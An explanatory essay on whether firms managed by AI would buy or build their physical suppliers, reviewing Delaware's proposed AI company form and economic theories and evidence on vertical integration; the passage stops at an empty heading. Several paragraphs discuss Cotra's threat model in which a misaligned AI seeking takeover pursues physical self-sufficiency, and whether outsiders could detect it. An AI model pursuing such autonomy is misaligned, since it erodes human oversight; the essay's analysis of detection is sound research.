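# Would firms run by AI buy up their physical suppliers, and could outsiders tell?

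## What would it mean for an AI-run firm to integrate backward?

Suppose an AI manages a company whose data centre draws a constant 300 megawatts, or about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year. The AI could buy this electricity from the grid at the going price, but every $10 increase per megawatt-hour would then add about $26 million to the yearly bill. It could instead sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from a plant that someone else owns, and fix the terms for twenty years, or it could buy the plant.

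Economists call this a make-or-buy decision, because the firm can either produce an input itself or buy it from another firm. A company that buys the plant integrates backward, meaning that it comes to own the production of something it used to buy. It could also integrate backward by building its own capacity. "Backward" means along the supply chain, away from the customer and towards the inputs. The firm faces the same decision about the robots that might maintain the data centre and the contractors who would build the next one.

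### The steps between market and ownership

An AI-run firm could buy power at the going price, own the power plant, or choose an arrangement in between. The table lists the usual steps along this range.

| Step | What the company gets | Who decides what the contract leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spot purchase | Power for the next hour, day or month | The plant's owner |
| Long contract | Power for ten or twenty years on agreed terms | The plant's owner |
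| Minority stake | A share of the profits, perhaps a seat on the board | The majority owner, subject to any veto the company has negotiated |
| Joint venture | Part of a business that it sets up with a partner | Both partners, under the terms of the venture |
| Acquisition | An existing plant, with its staff and contracts | The company |
| Building new | A plant that did not exist before | The company |

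The last column matters because nobody can write a twenty-year contract that foresees everything. If the plant needs a new turbine in the eighth year, or a neighbouring factory offers to pay for extra output, and the contract covers neither case, the plant's owner decides what to do. Economists call the owner's right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover "residual control rights", and these rights are central to one of the main theories of why firms take over suppliers.

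A company fully integrates backward only if it buys or builds the plant that supplies it. A long contract does not count, even for the plant's entire output, though one that lets the buyer choose when the plant runs comes close in practice. Buying an existing plant leaves the region's generating capacity unchanged, while building a new one adds capacity and requires permits, builders and usually years of work. In both cases the company has moved only one step back in its supply chain. It still buys fuel and spare parts, and it may well pay another business to operate the plant.

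### How much of the management has to be AI?

An AI-run firm here means one in which AI systems make the main decisions on strategy, spending and suppliers, regardless of which people formally own it or sign for it. Firms can approach this by degrees. In the mildest case, the AI compares the three ways of getting power and a human board chooses among them. Further along, the AI negotiates with the plant's owner, drafts the contract and pays the bills, but a person must approve anything above a spending limit. Further still, the AI picks the deal and a human officer signs because the law requires a signature.

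Only a firm of the last kind clearly fits the definition. Firms that require human approval are hard to classify, especially from outside, because the paperwork looks the same whether the approval is real or a formality. An officer who turns down one proposal in three is running the firm, while one who has approved the last thousand without reading them is closer to just signing the forms.

The known cases of AI management are small. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the employees. Nobody has documented a large firm that AI runs without people in charge. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes the most extreme version, a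 hypothetical firm in which every worker and manager is an AI. Patel was only 25% sure that this picture was roughly right.

### Who holds title to the power plant?

Under current law an AI cannot own the plant, because only people and legal entities such as companies can own property. The company would hold title, people would own the company directly or through other entities, and a human officer would normally sign the purchase. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, which could otherwise let an AI own property, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474*, introduced in 2026, would also void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. That rule would arguably not cover a firm whose human director signs whatever the AI selects, because the firm has appointed only the human.

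The law is less settled on who may manage a company than on who may own property. John Nay, chief executive of the company Norm Ai, argued with a co-author in 2023 that nothing in the law of several American states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay now leads an effort with the state of Delaware to give such companies their own legal form. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) sets out the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so both writers have a stake in it. In an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, an AI agent would manage the day-to-day business and could direct the company to hold and sell property and take on debts. A single person or entity, the "member", would own the company and be responsible for keeping enough capital in it.

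Under the draft text, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the AIC could take title to the power plant on the AI's decision. The member, who must be a human being or an ordinary Delaware entity, would sign the company's filings with the state. One AIC could not be the member of another, so an AIC could not directly take over a supplier that was also an AIC. Long contracts would be awkward, because the programme would end after 30 months, long before a twenty-year power purchase agreement expired. Applicants would have to describe any commitments that would outlast the programme, explain how they would keep meeting them, and swear that they can terminate the AI agent. Quinn reported that, as of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

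Ownership by the AI itself would need much larger changes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, treats this as one possible future. Lawmakers would have to create rules under which an AI agent held assets in its own name that a court could seize to pay damages. Even without such rules, a company can integrate backward on an AI's decision today, for example by buying a power plant, provided that someone with authority signs. Human ownership does mean that a person keeps the legal right to refuse the purchase, sell the plant or replace the AI.

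### Ownership and physical autonomy

Physical autonomy is the ability of an AI-run firm to keep its machines powered, repaired and replaced without the consent or labour of outsiders. Ownership can reduce the need for consent, since a firm that owns its power plant does not need a seller to renew the contract. But ownership alone does not reduce the need for labour. If the turbines cannot run without human engineers, the new owner depends on those engineers as much as the old one did. A firm can also gain autonomy without owning more, for instance by using its robots to maintain machines it rents.

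Autonomy is a matter of degree. At the far end, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expects a period before that point in which people still do scattered tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a later conversation between Cotra and Lee, discusses weaker milestones that depend on, for example, how many people a population of AIs would still need and whether those people would need their own expertise or could simply follow the AI's instructions.

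### Why anyone asks

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-factory equipment will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She adds in a footnote that AI companies "can try to vertically integrate" where suppliers are not automating as fast as they can. On this reasoning, a company whose electricity supplier refuses to let robots do the maintenance could buy the supplier and have robots do it.

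The remark is half a sentence long, and Cotra gives no examples of firms that have bought suppliers for this reason. It also applies to AI companies in general, including those that people run. It is therefore a hypothesis about motive that needs testing against what firms have done when their suppliers lagged behind.

The idea of watching for such steps comes from the same post, where Cotra writes that an AI model trying to take over the world would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could look for signs of this. She means a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and she does not mention corporate purchases. Watching purchases for such signs would be harder, because a company that buys a power plant may only want cheap, steady power. The absence of purchases would also be weak reassurance, since Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems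 could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

Economists approach the same subject through an older question, which Hadfield and Koh phrase as "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" The traditional answer, from Austin Robinson and Ronald Coase in the 1930s, is that large organisations become too hard to coordinate. Later writers added the difficulty of passing on knowledge and of getting employees to act in the firm's interest. Hadfield and Koh observe that many of these limits seem specific to humans. People can pass on only some of what they know, and most would prefer not to work, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers can in principle design them not to shirk. The chapter cites a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which a gradual fall in the cost of combining very different skills in one firm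 causes the economy to shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

That result concerns the scope of firms in general. A company that expands from search engines into insurance grows in scope without taking over any supplier. Hadfield and Koh also expect AI agents to make markets work more smoothly by searching for products and checking prices, which would favour buying from suppliers over owning them. They leave the question of which effect is stronger for other economists to work on.

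Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* makes the case for integration more bluntly, asking why a firm that can copy its best workers at will would pay another firm's markup. But the essay does not predict one giant firm, because Patel thinks internal plans drift away from reality unless profits and losses in a market correct them. Integration is also harder when the supplier is physical. A firm can copy the software that designs a turbine or manages a power station, but the turbine still takes metal, factory time and somebody to install it, which an established supplier already has.

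### Two inquiries and the evidence for each

Nobody has directly observed, at any scale that matters, whether AI-run firms would buy up or build their physical suppliers. Any answer has to draw on economic theory devised for firms run by people, the record of what those firms have done, and a handful of small trials of AI managers. All of this may apply poorly to AI-run firms. Hadfield and Koh warn that even if AI agents behave as optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising, and a theory that assumes a firm seeks profit will mispredict one whose management is after something else. The power deals of today's AI companies are evidence about the price of electricity and the difficulty of getting it, but people made those decisions.

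The evidence is better on whether outsiders could tell, because company registers, permits and merger filings already exist and anyone can examine what they reveal about ordinary firms. But nobody has yet observed a firm gaining physical autonomy, so there is no known case to check indicators against. An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a firm is gaining autonomy than if it is not. Buying a power plant would not be one if ordinary firms with the same need for electricity bought plants just as often. Even basic facts about who manages a firm may be only partly visible. The Delaware House of Representatives draft would require an AI company's public certificate of formation to state that an AI agent manages the business, but Quinn notes that many of the records submitted to state regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

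## Why do firms take over their suppliers?

Economists have several explanations for why a firm would own a supplier instead of buying from it, all of them about firms run by people. Most start from something that can go wrong when two independent firms trade. A company that needs electricity gains little from owning a power plant if it can buy electricity cheaply and reliably for as long as it likes.

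### The cost of using a market

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices coordinate the whole economy, as economists then described. Inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, regardless of prices. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each deal. Economists now call these transaction costs, and include the cost of checking and enforcing the contracts.

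A long contract avoids repeated negotiation, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer knows about what it will want. The contract can then only set limits, and the buyer decides the details within them later. Once the buyer directs the work, the relationship starts to resemble a firm. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for commodities, because buyers and sellers of commodities can settle the main points in advance. By that logic, a company has more reason to employ the technicians who maintain its machines than to own its source of electricity.

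Managing work internally also costs money, and the cost rises as a firm takes on more. Managers make more mistakes, especially when the firm's activities are far apart or unlike one another. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. For example, a data-centre company should employ its own cleaners if supervising them would cost $2 million a year and finding, contracting and checking outside ones would cost $3 million. It should leave turbine repairs to an outside firm if dealing with that firm would cost $3 million and supervising the repairs itself would cost $4 million because its managers know nothing about turbines.

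New technology can make firms more or less likely to take over their suppliers. Coase pointed out that the telephone made it easier both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant seller, so its effect on the size of firms depended on which cost fell more. The same is true of AI agents, which Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, expect to lower the cost of using markets. Government rules can also encourage integration. A sales tax does so because it falls on purchases but not on what a firm makes for itself, and rationing does so if it exempts firms that produce for their own use.

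Coase also considered whether firms might exist because some people enjoy directing others and would pay to do it. He set the idea aside because most human managers are instead paid for directing work.

So the theory predicts ownership when running an activity inside the firm costs less, at the margin, than buying its product. This prediction alone is hard to test, because anyone can explain a takeover afterwards by saying that using the market must have been costly. Oliver Williamson recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that the idea had a poor reputation among economists for this reason. He spent much of his career working out which transactions would be costly, so that the theory could make testable predictions.

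### Equipment that suits only one buyer

Williamson's main answer was asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value if it is used for a different customer or supplier. A standard lorry has almost none, because its owner can drive it to another customer, while a gas plant built beside a data centre, with no connection to the grid, has a lot. Specificity can also come from a special design, from skills that workers learn for one customer, from capacity that a supplier adds for one large order, or from timing, when a late delivery would stop everything else.

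Many suppliers may compete for the contract at the start, but once one of them has made an investment specific to the buyer, neither side can easily leave. This does little harm while conditions stay as the contract assumed. When something large and unexpected happens, the two have to agree on how to change the contract, and each has a reason to bargain for its own benefit, even if the delay hurts them both. Within one firm, a common boss can decide. That decision is usually final, because courts hear disputes between companies but usually don't hear disputes between divisions of the same company.

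Specificity and uncertainty cause problems when they occur together, because surprises don't matter much if the buyer can easily switch suppliers, and the original contract is enough if nothing changes. Williamson also thought frequency mattered, because a firm needs regular work to spread the cost of setting up its own department. A data centre uses power every hour but may need a construction crew only once every few years.

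Williamson notes that buyers can make an investment less specific by redesigning the product to be less specialised, though this reduces its performance somewhat. A company that worries about depending on one robot maker could choose a standard robot that does the job slightly worse. Otherwise, long contracts with safeguards suit cases between ordinary purchases and ownership. The theory predicts ownership when the assets are highly specific, the parties trade often, and they will probably have to adapt to large surprises that no contract covers.

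### Hold-up

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) focused on hold-up, one danger of specific investments. Hold-up occurs when one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot use elsewhere.

A supplier could, for example, spend $100 million on a plant that would be worth $150 million to one buyer and $40 million to anyone else. Building it is worthwhile because it creates $50 million more than it costs. But if the two firms settle the price only after the plant is built, the supplier has already spent its money and can get only $40 million elsewhere if the talks fail. Reaching a deal is therefore worth $110 million to the two firms together. If they split this equally, the supplier ends up with 40 + 55 = $95 million, which is $5 million less than it spent, so a supplier that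 foresees this won't build the plant.

The result depends on how specific the plant is to one customer. If it is worth *s* million dollars to other customers, the supplier receives *s* plus half of (150 − *s*), or 75 + *s*/2. That covers the $100 million cost only if *s* is at least 50. If others would value the plant at $80 million, the supplier receives $115 million, so it builds the plant without special protection.

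If the buyer builds the plant itself, it spends $100 million, gets $150 million and has nobody to bargain with, but ownership is only one solution. The buyer could instead pay the supplier $10 million in advance, which would turn the supplier's $5 million loss into a $5 million profit, provided the supplier builds the plant it promised. Or the two could agree on a price of $120 million before construction starts. The buyer would then be tempted to force the price down to $95 million, saving $25 million, but it might keep to the agreement if it expected to lose more than that in future business by breaking it. Klein and colleagues think firms rely heavily on this concern for reputation, which protects a supplier only as long as the buyer wants to keep trading.

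Buyer and supplier can each exploit the other's dependence. In an example from the same article, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so the publisher can push the rent down to nearly that. But a newspaper has to come out on time, so the press's owner can exploit it too. If the owner claims that the press has broken down, the newspaper may pay more than it agreed to. This may explain why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers, who could wait and use a printer anywhere, generally did not. The article gives the same explanation for why oil producers and refiners tend to own pipelines, which connect particular wells to particular refineries, but have little need to own tankers, which can carry anyone's oil. The article's most famous case, General Motors' takeover of the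 car-body maker Fisher Body, later became the subject of a long dispute.

Buying a company does not solve hold-up by its workers. Klein and colleagues describe a farmer who has spent $300,000 on a crop of peaches that is now ripe and worth $400,000. If a union is the only source of pickers, it could demand almost the whole value of the crop, since unpicked fruit is worth nothing. The farmer cannot own the pickers and has to rely on contracts and reputation. The engineers of a newly bought power plant could hold up its owner in the same way.

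A firm that could supply itself can sometimes get a better price from its supplier without actually doing so. The article suggests that John D. Rockefeller got discounts from railways by threatening to build a pipeline beside them. A company that announces plans for its own power plant might likewise be trying to get a better price from its current supplier.

The hold-up theory predicts that a firm will own its supplier when the investment behind their trade is worth much less to anyone else and neither contracts nor reputation can protect it at a reasonable price.

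### Who decides when the contract is silent

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that this argument does not explain why a supplier who behaves selfishly when independent would behave better as the manager of a subsidiary. They argued that a takeover gives the buyer the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their view, it does not make people more honest or give the buyer information it could not have obtained by contract.

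Their example is a power station beside a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly with impure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for a contract to list them all. If the coal turns out to contain too much ash, a station that owns the mine can order the miners to dig in a cleaner part. If the mine owns the station instead, it can order changes to the boiler. If they are separate firms, each decides about its own equipment, and one may have to pay the other to cooperate.

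Grossman and Hart assume that the parties always eventually reach the sensible solution, because they can bargain once they know the problem. Ownership affects who pays whom in that bargain, and this influences how much effort managers put in beforehand on things that no contract can specify, such as setting up a well-run mine.

For example, suppose the mine's manager can make an effort that costs him 10 and adds 16 to the value of the trade with the power station, so it is worth making. The effort would also add 12 to what the mine could earn by selling to others. If the manager owns the mine, he can bargain for that 12, because he could sell elsewhere, plus half of the remaining 4. His gain of 14 is more than his cost, so he makes the effort. If the power station owns the mine, he can't sell its output to others and gets only half of the 16. That gain of 8 is less than his cost, so he doesn't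 make the effort.

Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, gives the general rule. Let *u* be the value a manager gets when the two sides trade, and *v* the value he could get without the other side, using only the assets he owns. For the best joint result, he should keep spending on effort until another dollar adds only a dollar to *u*:

*u*′ = 1

But because the two sides split the gains from bargaining equally, he actually stops when

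½*u*′ + ½*v*′ = 1

Moore assumes that an extra dollar of effort adds less to *v* than to *u*, so every manager puts in too little. Owning more assets raises *v*′ and brings a manager's effort closer to the right amount. But the buyer and the supplier cannot both own the same mine, so a takeover makes the buyer's managers try harder and the supplier's managers try less.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the theory to employees. It defines ownership as the power to exclude people from an asset, and uses a yacht as an example. A chef can spend 100 learning to cook dishes worth 240 to the yacht's only customer, a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef would have to split the 240 equally with the skipper and the tycoon. His share would be 80, less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper,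 so the chef splits the 240 only with the tycoon. His share is then 120, which makes learning worthwhile. When the owner is someone whose cooperation everyone needs, ownership can therefore improve other people's incentives too.

They also show that assets which are useless apart should have one owner. Nobody gains from giving the yacht's kitchen to the chef and its hull to the skipper, because each could then stop the other from using the yacht. A data centre and a power plant are in a similar position if they are connected only to each other, but not if both also connect to a large grid.

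*Internalizing Global Value Chains* (Alfaro, Antràs and colleagues, 2015) extends this logic to a chain of suppliers who work one after another. In its model, an independent supplier invests more than an owned one because it keeps more of the gain. If good early work makes later work more rewarding, the firm leaves the early suppliers independent and owns the later ones. If good early work makes later work less rewarding, it does the reverse. In neither case would it normally own the whole chain.

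The theory has known weaknesses. Moore concedes that its predictions can change radically if the parties bargain by different rules. He also thinks that disputes after a problem arises, which the model assumes do not happen, do more damage in practice than lost effort beforehand. In *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, Holmstrom (1999) objected that the theory, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This gap is serious for large companies, whose managers rarely own the power plants they run.

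With that caution, the theory predicts that a buyer will own its supplier when the efforts of the buyer's people matter more to the joint result than those of the supplier's people, or when the two firms' assets are worth little unless used together. It predicts that the firms will stay separate if both sides' efforts matter and each depends mainly on its own equipment.

Ajeya Cotra suggests that AI companies could integrate where their suppliers automate too slowly. If robots would cut the cost of running a power plant, though, a company that buys the plant's electricity could pay the owner to use them. Buying the plant makes sense only if that deal fails, for instance because automation requires hundreds of small changes that no contract could list in advance.

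### Two markups instead of one

A supplier with few competitors charges more than its costs. If its customer also has few competitors, the customer adds a second markup. Economists call this double marginalisation, and it leaves both firms worse off than they could be.

Suppose demand for a final product is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units sold. The supplier's input costs 20 a unit to make, and the buyer has no other costs. A firm that owned both stages would sell until the revenue from another unit, 100 − 2*Q*, fell to 20. It would sell 40 units at a price of 60, earning 40 on each unit and 1,600 in total.

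If the firms are separate and the supplier charges *w* per unit, the buyer treats *w* as its cost and orders (100 − *w*)/2 units. The supplier earns (*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* is 60. The buyer then sells only 20 units, at 80 each. The supplier earns 800 and the buyer 400, so together they make 1,200. Merging would add 400 to their profits, and customers would pay 60 instead of 80.

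A contract can achieve the same thing, as Klein and colleagues point out. If the supplier sold the input at its cost of 20 and charged a fixed fee of, say, 1,000, the buyer would sell 40 units and keep 600, while the supplier would earn 1,000. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both better off than before.

Dwarkesh Patel asks why a firm that can copy its best workers would pay another firm's markup. A firm that buys a profitable supplier still pays for the markup, because the seller will want a price that reflects its future profits. In the example, the supplier's owners would want at least the value of earning 800 in every period. The gain from the merger is the extra 400, which the firms earn by selling more. A firm that builds its own capacity avoids paying for the supplier's profits, but it has to produce about as cheaply as the supplier does.

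The theory of double marginalisation predicts that a firm will buy its supplier when both can set prices well above cost and they cannot agree on a fixed fee or a set quantity.

### Shortages

Prices do not always rise enough to clear a shortage. Regulation or old contracts may hold them down, and then some buyers go without. Firms often say they want to own a supplier to be sure of getting what they need. Klein and colleagues treat this motive as separate from hold-up, since it can arise even when everyone keeps their promises.

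Dennis Carlton (1979), in *Vertical Integration in Competitive Markets under Uncertainty*, explained which part of its needs a firm would want to produce itself. Suppose a supplier has to produce before it knows how much it will sell. If each unit costs 10 to make and it expects to sell four out of five, it must charge 12.50 to break even. A buyer that is certain to use a unit could make it for 10. The buyer therefore saves money by producing what it will almost certainly need and buying the rest on the market when demand is unusually high. A data centre that draws a constant 300 megawatts has this kind of steady demand. But a long contract in which the buyer promises to pay for a fixed amount would remove the supplier's risk just as well.

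In *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance* (1993), Patrick Bolton and Michael Whinston studied buyers who depend on a supplier that sometimes cannot serve them all. A buyer that owns the supplier is in a stronger position when supplies run short, so it invests more in its own business. The other buyers invest less because they are less sure of getting what they need. One buyer may therefore gain from taking over the supplier even though the group as a whole loses. Buying existing capacity also does not increase the total supply, so one firm's purchase can make others want to secure their own supply.

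Firms facing a shortage are therefore more likely to own their supply when interruptions are expensive, their needs are steady, and no supplier can credibly promise to serve them first. If the whole market is short, a firm has a stronger reason to build new capacity than to buy an existing supplier.

### Keeping an input from rivals

A firm may also buy a supplier so that the supplier stops selling to the firm's competitors or charges them more. Economists call this foreclosure. The firm gives up the supplier's profits on the lost sales, so foreclosure is profitable only if the firm wins enough of its competitors' customers.

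Suppose a supplier earns 5 on each unit it sells to its new owner's rival, and the owner earns 20 on each finished product it sells. If the rival needs one unit per product and cannot buy it elsewhere, cutting off the rival costs the supplier 5 for every sale the rival loses. The owner breaks even if one in four of the rival's customers switches to it, and profits if more do. If the rival can buy the same input elsewhere at a similar price, it loses few customers, and the owner gives up the supplier's sales for little gain.

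If this is the motive, we would expect firms to own suppliers when the input has few other sources, new ones would take a long time to appear, and rivals' customers would readily switch. Competition authorities look for the same conditions when they examine mergers between buyers and suppliers, which makes buying a supplier for this reason unattractive to a firm that expects scrutiny.

### Young industries and mature ones

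George Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, explained why firms in one industry may make their own inputs at first and buy them later. Some tasks become much cheaper when one business does them on a large scale, so a specialist could do them for the whole industry, but only if the industry needs enough of them. If a specialist toolmaker needs orders for 200 machines a year to cover its costs, three firms that each want 20 cannot support it, but thirty such firms can.

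Firms in a young industry also need materials and equipment that nobody else makes yet, so they have to design and produce their own. As the industry grows, specialists appear and the firms hand this work to them. If the industry later declines, the surviving firms may have to take the work back.

Stigler's argument predicts that firms will own production of an input when total demand for it is too small to support a specialist. Unlike most of the other theories, it mainly predicts that firms will build their own capacity, since a very young industry may have no suppliers to buy.

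### What ownership costs

If owning suppliers had only benefits, firms would keep buying them until one firm was left. Williamson considers a buyer that takes over a supplier, lets it run as before, and interferes only when doing so increases their total profit. It seems the combined firm could then never do worse than the two separate ones.

The plan fails because neither side can rely on the other's promises. The owner promises to let the supplier's manager keep the division's profits, but the owner also controls the accounts and can lower those profits by changing the internal price or charging more for depreciation. The manager promises to take good care of equipment he no longer owns, but neglect takes time to show and is hard to prove. The owner can also interfere for its own benefit and claim that the whole firm gained. The manager expects all this, so he works less hard than he did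 when he owned the business. Grossman and Hart reach a similar conclusion without relying on false accounts. They argue that an owner cannot promise in advance how it will use its rights when something unforeseen happens.

A firm that makes its own supplies may also lose the advantages of scale and specialisation. If robots are cheapest to make in a factory that produces 10,000 a year and the firm needs 500, it can build a small factory with a higher cost per robot, or a large one and sell 9,500 robots to others. Some of those customers would be its competitors, who might not want to depend on it. An independent robot maker can serve all of them and learn from each one's problems. It can also offset a fall in one customer's orders against a rise in another's, while a factory that serves only its owner has idle capacity whenever the owner needs less.

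Ownership also ties up capital. Suppose a power plant costs $500 million and earns 8% a year, and the company could earn 15% by spending the money on its main business at similar risk. Owning the plant would cost it $35 million a year in lost profit. The loss is smaller if the company can borrow cheaply against the plant, since its own money stays free for other uses. But the company still bears the risk that a better technology will make the plant obsolete, a risk it could leave to the supplier by signing a short contract instead.

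Bargaining continues inside the firm after a takeover. Divisions argue over internal prices and compete for investment, and an acquired supplier may persuade head office to keep buying from it when an outside firm would be cheaper. Williamson expects such politics to get worse as firms grow. Each takeover also brings fixed costs, such as combining the two organisations. In Alfaro and colleagues' model, more productive firms own more of their suppliers because they can spread these costs over more output.

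### The conditions together

The table lists the conditions under which each mechanism favours owning a supplier or buying from it. Several mechanisms can apply to the same supplier and favour different choices, so their relative size matters more than their number. A condition in the middle column is not a reason to own the supplier if a long contract would do the same job.

| Mechanism | Favours owning | Favours buying |
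|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs | Deals are hard to negotiate and check | The input is standard and many firms sell it |
| Asset specificity | Assets suit one buyer, trade is frequent and large surprises are likely | Assets have other uses, or conditions are stable |
| Hold-up | Nothing protects the investment once it is made | A contract, advance payment or reputation protects it |
| Control rights | The buyer's effort matters most, or the assets are useless apart | The supplier's effort and knowledge matter most |
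| Double marginalisation | Both firms charge high markups and cannot agree on a fixed fee | One stage is competitive, or a fixed fee works |
| Shortage | Needs are steady and interruptions expensive | Supply is plentiful, or a supplier can guarantee it |
| Foreclosure | Rivals have no other source and their customers would switch | Rivals can buy elsewhere |
| Industry size | Demand is too small to support specialists | Specialists already serve many buyers |
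| Scale and capital | The firm can use an efficient plant's whole output and finance it cheaply | An efficient plant is far too large, or the money earns more elsewhere |

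## How well do these theories explain what firms have done?

Most tests of these theories concern which inputs firms make and which they buy. Transaction-cost theory does well in these tests, but later research on what factories ship and to whom found that many firms hardly use the suppliers they own. All of this evidence comes from firms run by people.

### Car parts and coal

When a firm makes a part itself, nobody can directly observe how much trouble it would have had buying the part under contract. Researchers instead identify features of an input that should make contracts troublesome, and check whether firms tend to make inputs with those features themselves.

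Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, studied which parts General Motors and Ford made themselves and which they bought. They focused on know-how more than machinery. A supplier that helps to develop a new part learns things that its competitors don't know. By the time production starts, the carmaker would lose time and money by switching, so the supplier can ask for a higher price. If this worries carmakers, they should make the parts that take the most engineering effort to design. Monteverde and Teece estimated how each feature of a part changed the probability that the carmaker made it. As they expected, carmakers were more likely to make parts that took more engineering effort. They were also more likely to make parts that suited only one firm's cars.

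Parts that take a lot of engineering are usually complicated too. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, note that measures of engineering effort can't easily separate specialised knowledge from complexity. Transaction-cost theory predicts ownership in both cases, so a link between engineering effort and ownership supports the theory without showing which of the two mattered.

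A coal mine and the power plant beside it more closely resemble a power plant and its data centre. Joskow (1984), in *Vertical integration and long term contracts*, studied American power plants that burn coal, including some built beside a mine. Such a plant saves on transport, but it has no other cheap source of coal and the mine has no other nearby customer. Joskow searched industry directories for mines that belonged to electricity companies, and looked up who owned each mine that had a contract with a plant next door. Electricity companies were more likely to own the mine when the plant stood beside it. However, few plants stand beside a mine, and most American power plants that burn coal buy it from independent mines.

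Electricity companies often buy coal under long contracts. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) examined 277 coal contracts and found that buyers and sellers committed themselves for longer when their investments were more specific to each other. When coal prices fell in the mid-1980s, many electricity companies ended up paying more than the market price, but Joskow's later work found that they generally kept to their contracts. Asset specificity therefore made firms want protection, as the theory predicts, but a contract usually gave them enough.

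### The wider evidence

Lafontaine and Slade collected the tests that other economists had published. The table counts the studies they list for each kind of asset specificity.

| What ties the investment to one partner | Studies | Clearly more ownership | Clearly less ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Skills and know-how | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Capacity for one large buyer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
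| Location | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The one clear exception concerned shoemakers that owned shops, which is integration towards customers, not suppliers. Uncertainty also had the predicted effect wherever its effect was clear. Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of the evidence for transaction-cost theory "overwhelming".

The survey includes very few direct tests of the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, which sometimes makes the opposite prediction to transaction-cost theory. If a supplier's own research becomes more valuable to the buyer, both firms have more to lose if their deal breaks down, so transaction-cost theory predicts a takeover. But property-rights theory predicts that the supplier will stay independent, so that it has a reason to do the research. As property-rights theory would predict, one study in the survey, by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors,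 found that British manufacturers were less likely to own suppliers in research-intensive industries, and more likely to own suppliers if their own industry was research-intensive.

Many tests of these theories rely on managers to say how specialised an input is, and a manager whose firm makes a part may be more inclined to call it special. Most tests also compare firms at one point in time, so they can't show what happens when a firm buys a supplier. *Vertical Integration, Supplier Behavior, and Quality Upgrading among Exporters*, by Hansman, Hjort and colleagues, does show this for Peruvian firms that make fishmeal. Independent suppliers could sell to any plant that paid by the kilo, so they had good reason to maximise quantity. Once a fishmeal firm owned them and they could no longer sell elsewhere, they put more effort into quality and less into quantity. Ownership can therefore change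 how a supplier works, at least where a contract can measure only part of what the buyer wants.

### Fisher Body

The best-known case in this literature is General Motors' takeover of Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher, at cost plus 17.6%. The contract protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment to make bodies for General Motors' cars. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, demand for closed cars then grew much faster than either company expected. The price became too generous, and Fisher refused to build its plants beside General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors solved the problem by taking Fisher over completely in 1926.

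In 2000 several scholars went back to the historical records and disputed this account. General Motors had already bought 60% of Fisher's shares in 1919, so the two firms were hardly independent. Ronald Coase found no evidence of a hold-up and showed that Fisher had in fact put plants near General Motors' factories. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued that the companies trusted each other, and that General Motors wanted to coordinate production better and keep the Fisher brothers as managers. Robert Freeland argued that the takeover made General Motors more vulnerable to hold-up, because the brothers could threaten to leave. Benjamin Klein replied with a narrower version of the story, about a 1925 dispute over a new plant in Flint, Michigan.

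Economists still disagree about the Fisher Body case. Lafontaine and Slade left it out of their tables because most of the articles about it are qualitative. The statistical support for transaction-cost theory therefore doesn't depend on who is right about the case.

### What owned suppliers ship

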